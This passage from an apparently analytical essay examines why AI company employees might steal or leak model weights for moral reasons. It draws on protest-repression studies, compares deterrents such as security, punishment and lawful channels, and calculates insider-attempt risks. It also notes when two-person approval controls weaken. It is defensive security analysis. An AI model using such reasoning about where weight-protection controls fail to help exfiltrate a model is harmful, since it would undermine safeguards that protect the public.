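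Few engineers live under the conditions that produce devoted actors. A lone employee with a strong opinion has no group of comrades to die for, though close friends who share the same fears about AI could inspire some of the same loyalty. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes brain studies in which people showed less activity in regions linked to weighing costs when they expressed willingness to fight and die for a sacred value. It notes that the volunteers were chosen for their extreme views. The studies are therefore a poor guide to AI staff as a whole, but somewhat more relevant to the rare person who would take a model, who would also be unusual.

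Sacred values can also protect a model. An engineer who would never release a possible weapon, whatever the cause, doesn't need the threat of prison to deter them. Someone can also have strong principles without being willing to take model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked his OpenAI shares only so that he could criticise the company.

### Threats can make people angry

Climate activists are a closer comparison than soldiers, because many of them knowingly break the law without using violence. Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, surveyed 1,375 people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a group known for disruptive protests. People who had experienced repression, such as surveillance, arrest, fines or jail, were more willing to join rule-breaking protests in future.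 Expecting repression had no direct effect on that willingness. People who expected it tended to feel more fear, which was linked to less willingness to break rules, but also more anger and contempt, which were linked to greater willingness.

The survey doesn't show that punishment made anyone bolder, because the most determined activists may get arrested most often, and people frightened by an arrest may have left the mailing list. Only about 1 percent of the 160,103 people invited entered the survey. Their median age was 63, so many had less of a career to lose than an engineer would.

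Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *A fight against all odds?*, Dono, Ayanian and Tausch gave 443 UK residents invented news articles that made the repression of climate protest seem more or less likely. The articles changed how risky people thought protest was, but had no direct effect on their intentions to join lawful or unlawful protests. The threat of repression did increase moral outrage, which was linked to stronger intentions to join both kinds. However, the participants were ordinary residents reporting their intentions, and they faced no real risk of punishment.

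Whether a punishment causes outrage depends on whether people think it is unjust. Most engineers would probably accept that a colleague who stole a dangerous model should go to prison. They would be much angrier if the company fired someone for reporting the danger, and some might then see theft as resistance. A company that wants its threats to work should therefore reserve them for theft and be seen to treat lawful critics well.

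### Which deterrents change the moral reason?

The table understates the value of security, because security can stop people it doesn't deter. A 10 percent chance of success is low enough to deter Ruth, but if she tried anyway, security would still stop her nine times out of ten. That holds whether she has a sacred value, a grievance or a foreign agent threatening her family, so the company doesn't have to know what she believes.

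Punishment and pay are still useful. Most recent offenders in Herbig's database had more than one motive, so the threat of punishment may outweigh the vanity or resentment that would otherwise push a sincere believer to act. Penalties can also deter people whose help a leaker needs, such as a colleague who has to approve a copy or a friend with a server to host it. These people may sympathise with the cause but be unwilling to risk prison for it.

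Doubt about whether a leak would do any good can weaken the moral reason for it. Ruth may think again if someone shows her that the company would keep its own copy and that its richest rivals would benefit first. She would have reason to distrust that argument from her employer, but might take it more seriously from an outside researcher who shares her worries. Discussing the decision with others would also help protect her from the unilateralist's curse.

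Persuading someone that a leak won't achieve its goal may not deter them. In experiments by Dono and colleagues, making protest seem less likely to achieve its political goal did not directly reduce people's intention to break rules, and earlier research that they cite found that people who doubted success were sometimes more willing to take extreme action. People can feel that blocking a road is right even if it changes nothing, and an engineer might publish a model for the same reason. Doubt about safety may deter such an engineer more than doubt about success, because someone who wants to protect the public has to take seriously the possibility that strangers will use the model to kill people, although nobody has tested this on engineers.

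A credible lawful route gives Ruth another way to pursue the same aim. Dono and colleagues cite studies suggesting that radical action becomes more likely as people lose faith in conventional action. The lawful route's appeal depends on how likely Ruth thinks it is to succeed, so a regulator who never replies or a company that dismisses critics reduces that appeal even if the law is strong.

Combining these measures probably works better than relying on any one. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate crime and found that punishment alone did not significantly deter companies, while combined approaches did. This evidence is only suggestive for an individual engineer, who, unlike a company, has a conscience and can go to prison.

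### How rare intentions add up

Even if almost nobody would take a model, a company with many people who could has a noticeable risk. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year, and that they decide independently. With 500 people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percent.

With 50 people, the chance is about 0.5 percent a year. Over ten years, it rises to 39 percent with 500 people and 4.9 percent with 50. Stopping nine out of ten attempts would reduce the risk of a successful theft about as much as cutting the number of people from 500 to 50. Doing both would reduce that risk to about 0.05 percent a year.

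The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. The table compares it with the two historical rates calculated earlier, for spies at wartime Los Alamos and for Americans with security clearances.

| Yearly chance per person | At least one among 500 people | At least one among 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,500 (Los Alamos) | 28% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 (invented) | 4.9% | 0.5% |
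| 1 in 1.5 million (clearance holders) | 0.03% | 0.003% |

An engineer who was thinking of taking a model would be unlikely to admit it in a staff survey. The lack of known cases isn't conclusive either, because a rate of one attempt per 10,000 person-years would produce no attempts about 74 percent of the time over the 3,000 person-years of access assumed earlier.

The other weak assumption is that employees decide independently, because a shocking event could change many minds at once. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. Resigning is lawful, but the episode shows how quickly nearly a whole staff can act together.

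Suppose staff discovered their company was helping to overturn an election, and each person's chance of trying to take the model rose to 1 in 100. Among 500 people, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 99 percent. Years without an attempt would not have predicted this, because the earlier rate came from people who had not faced that situation. A crisis could also reduce the risk, for instance if it led courts and journalists to act quickly and gave worried staff somewhere to take their concerns.

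A crisis of this kind would also weaken the rule that two people must approve a copy. If 500 people have access and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being willing to take the model, the chance that at least two are willing is about 96 percent. With 50 people it is about 9 percent, so a company that had limited access beforehand would be much safer even after its staff had lost faith in it.
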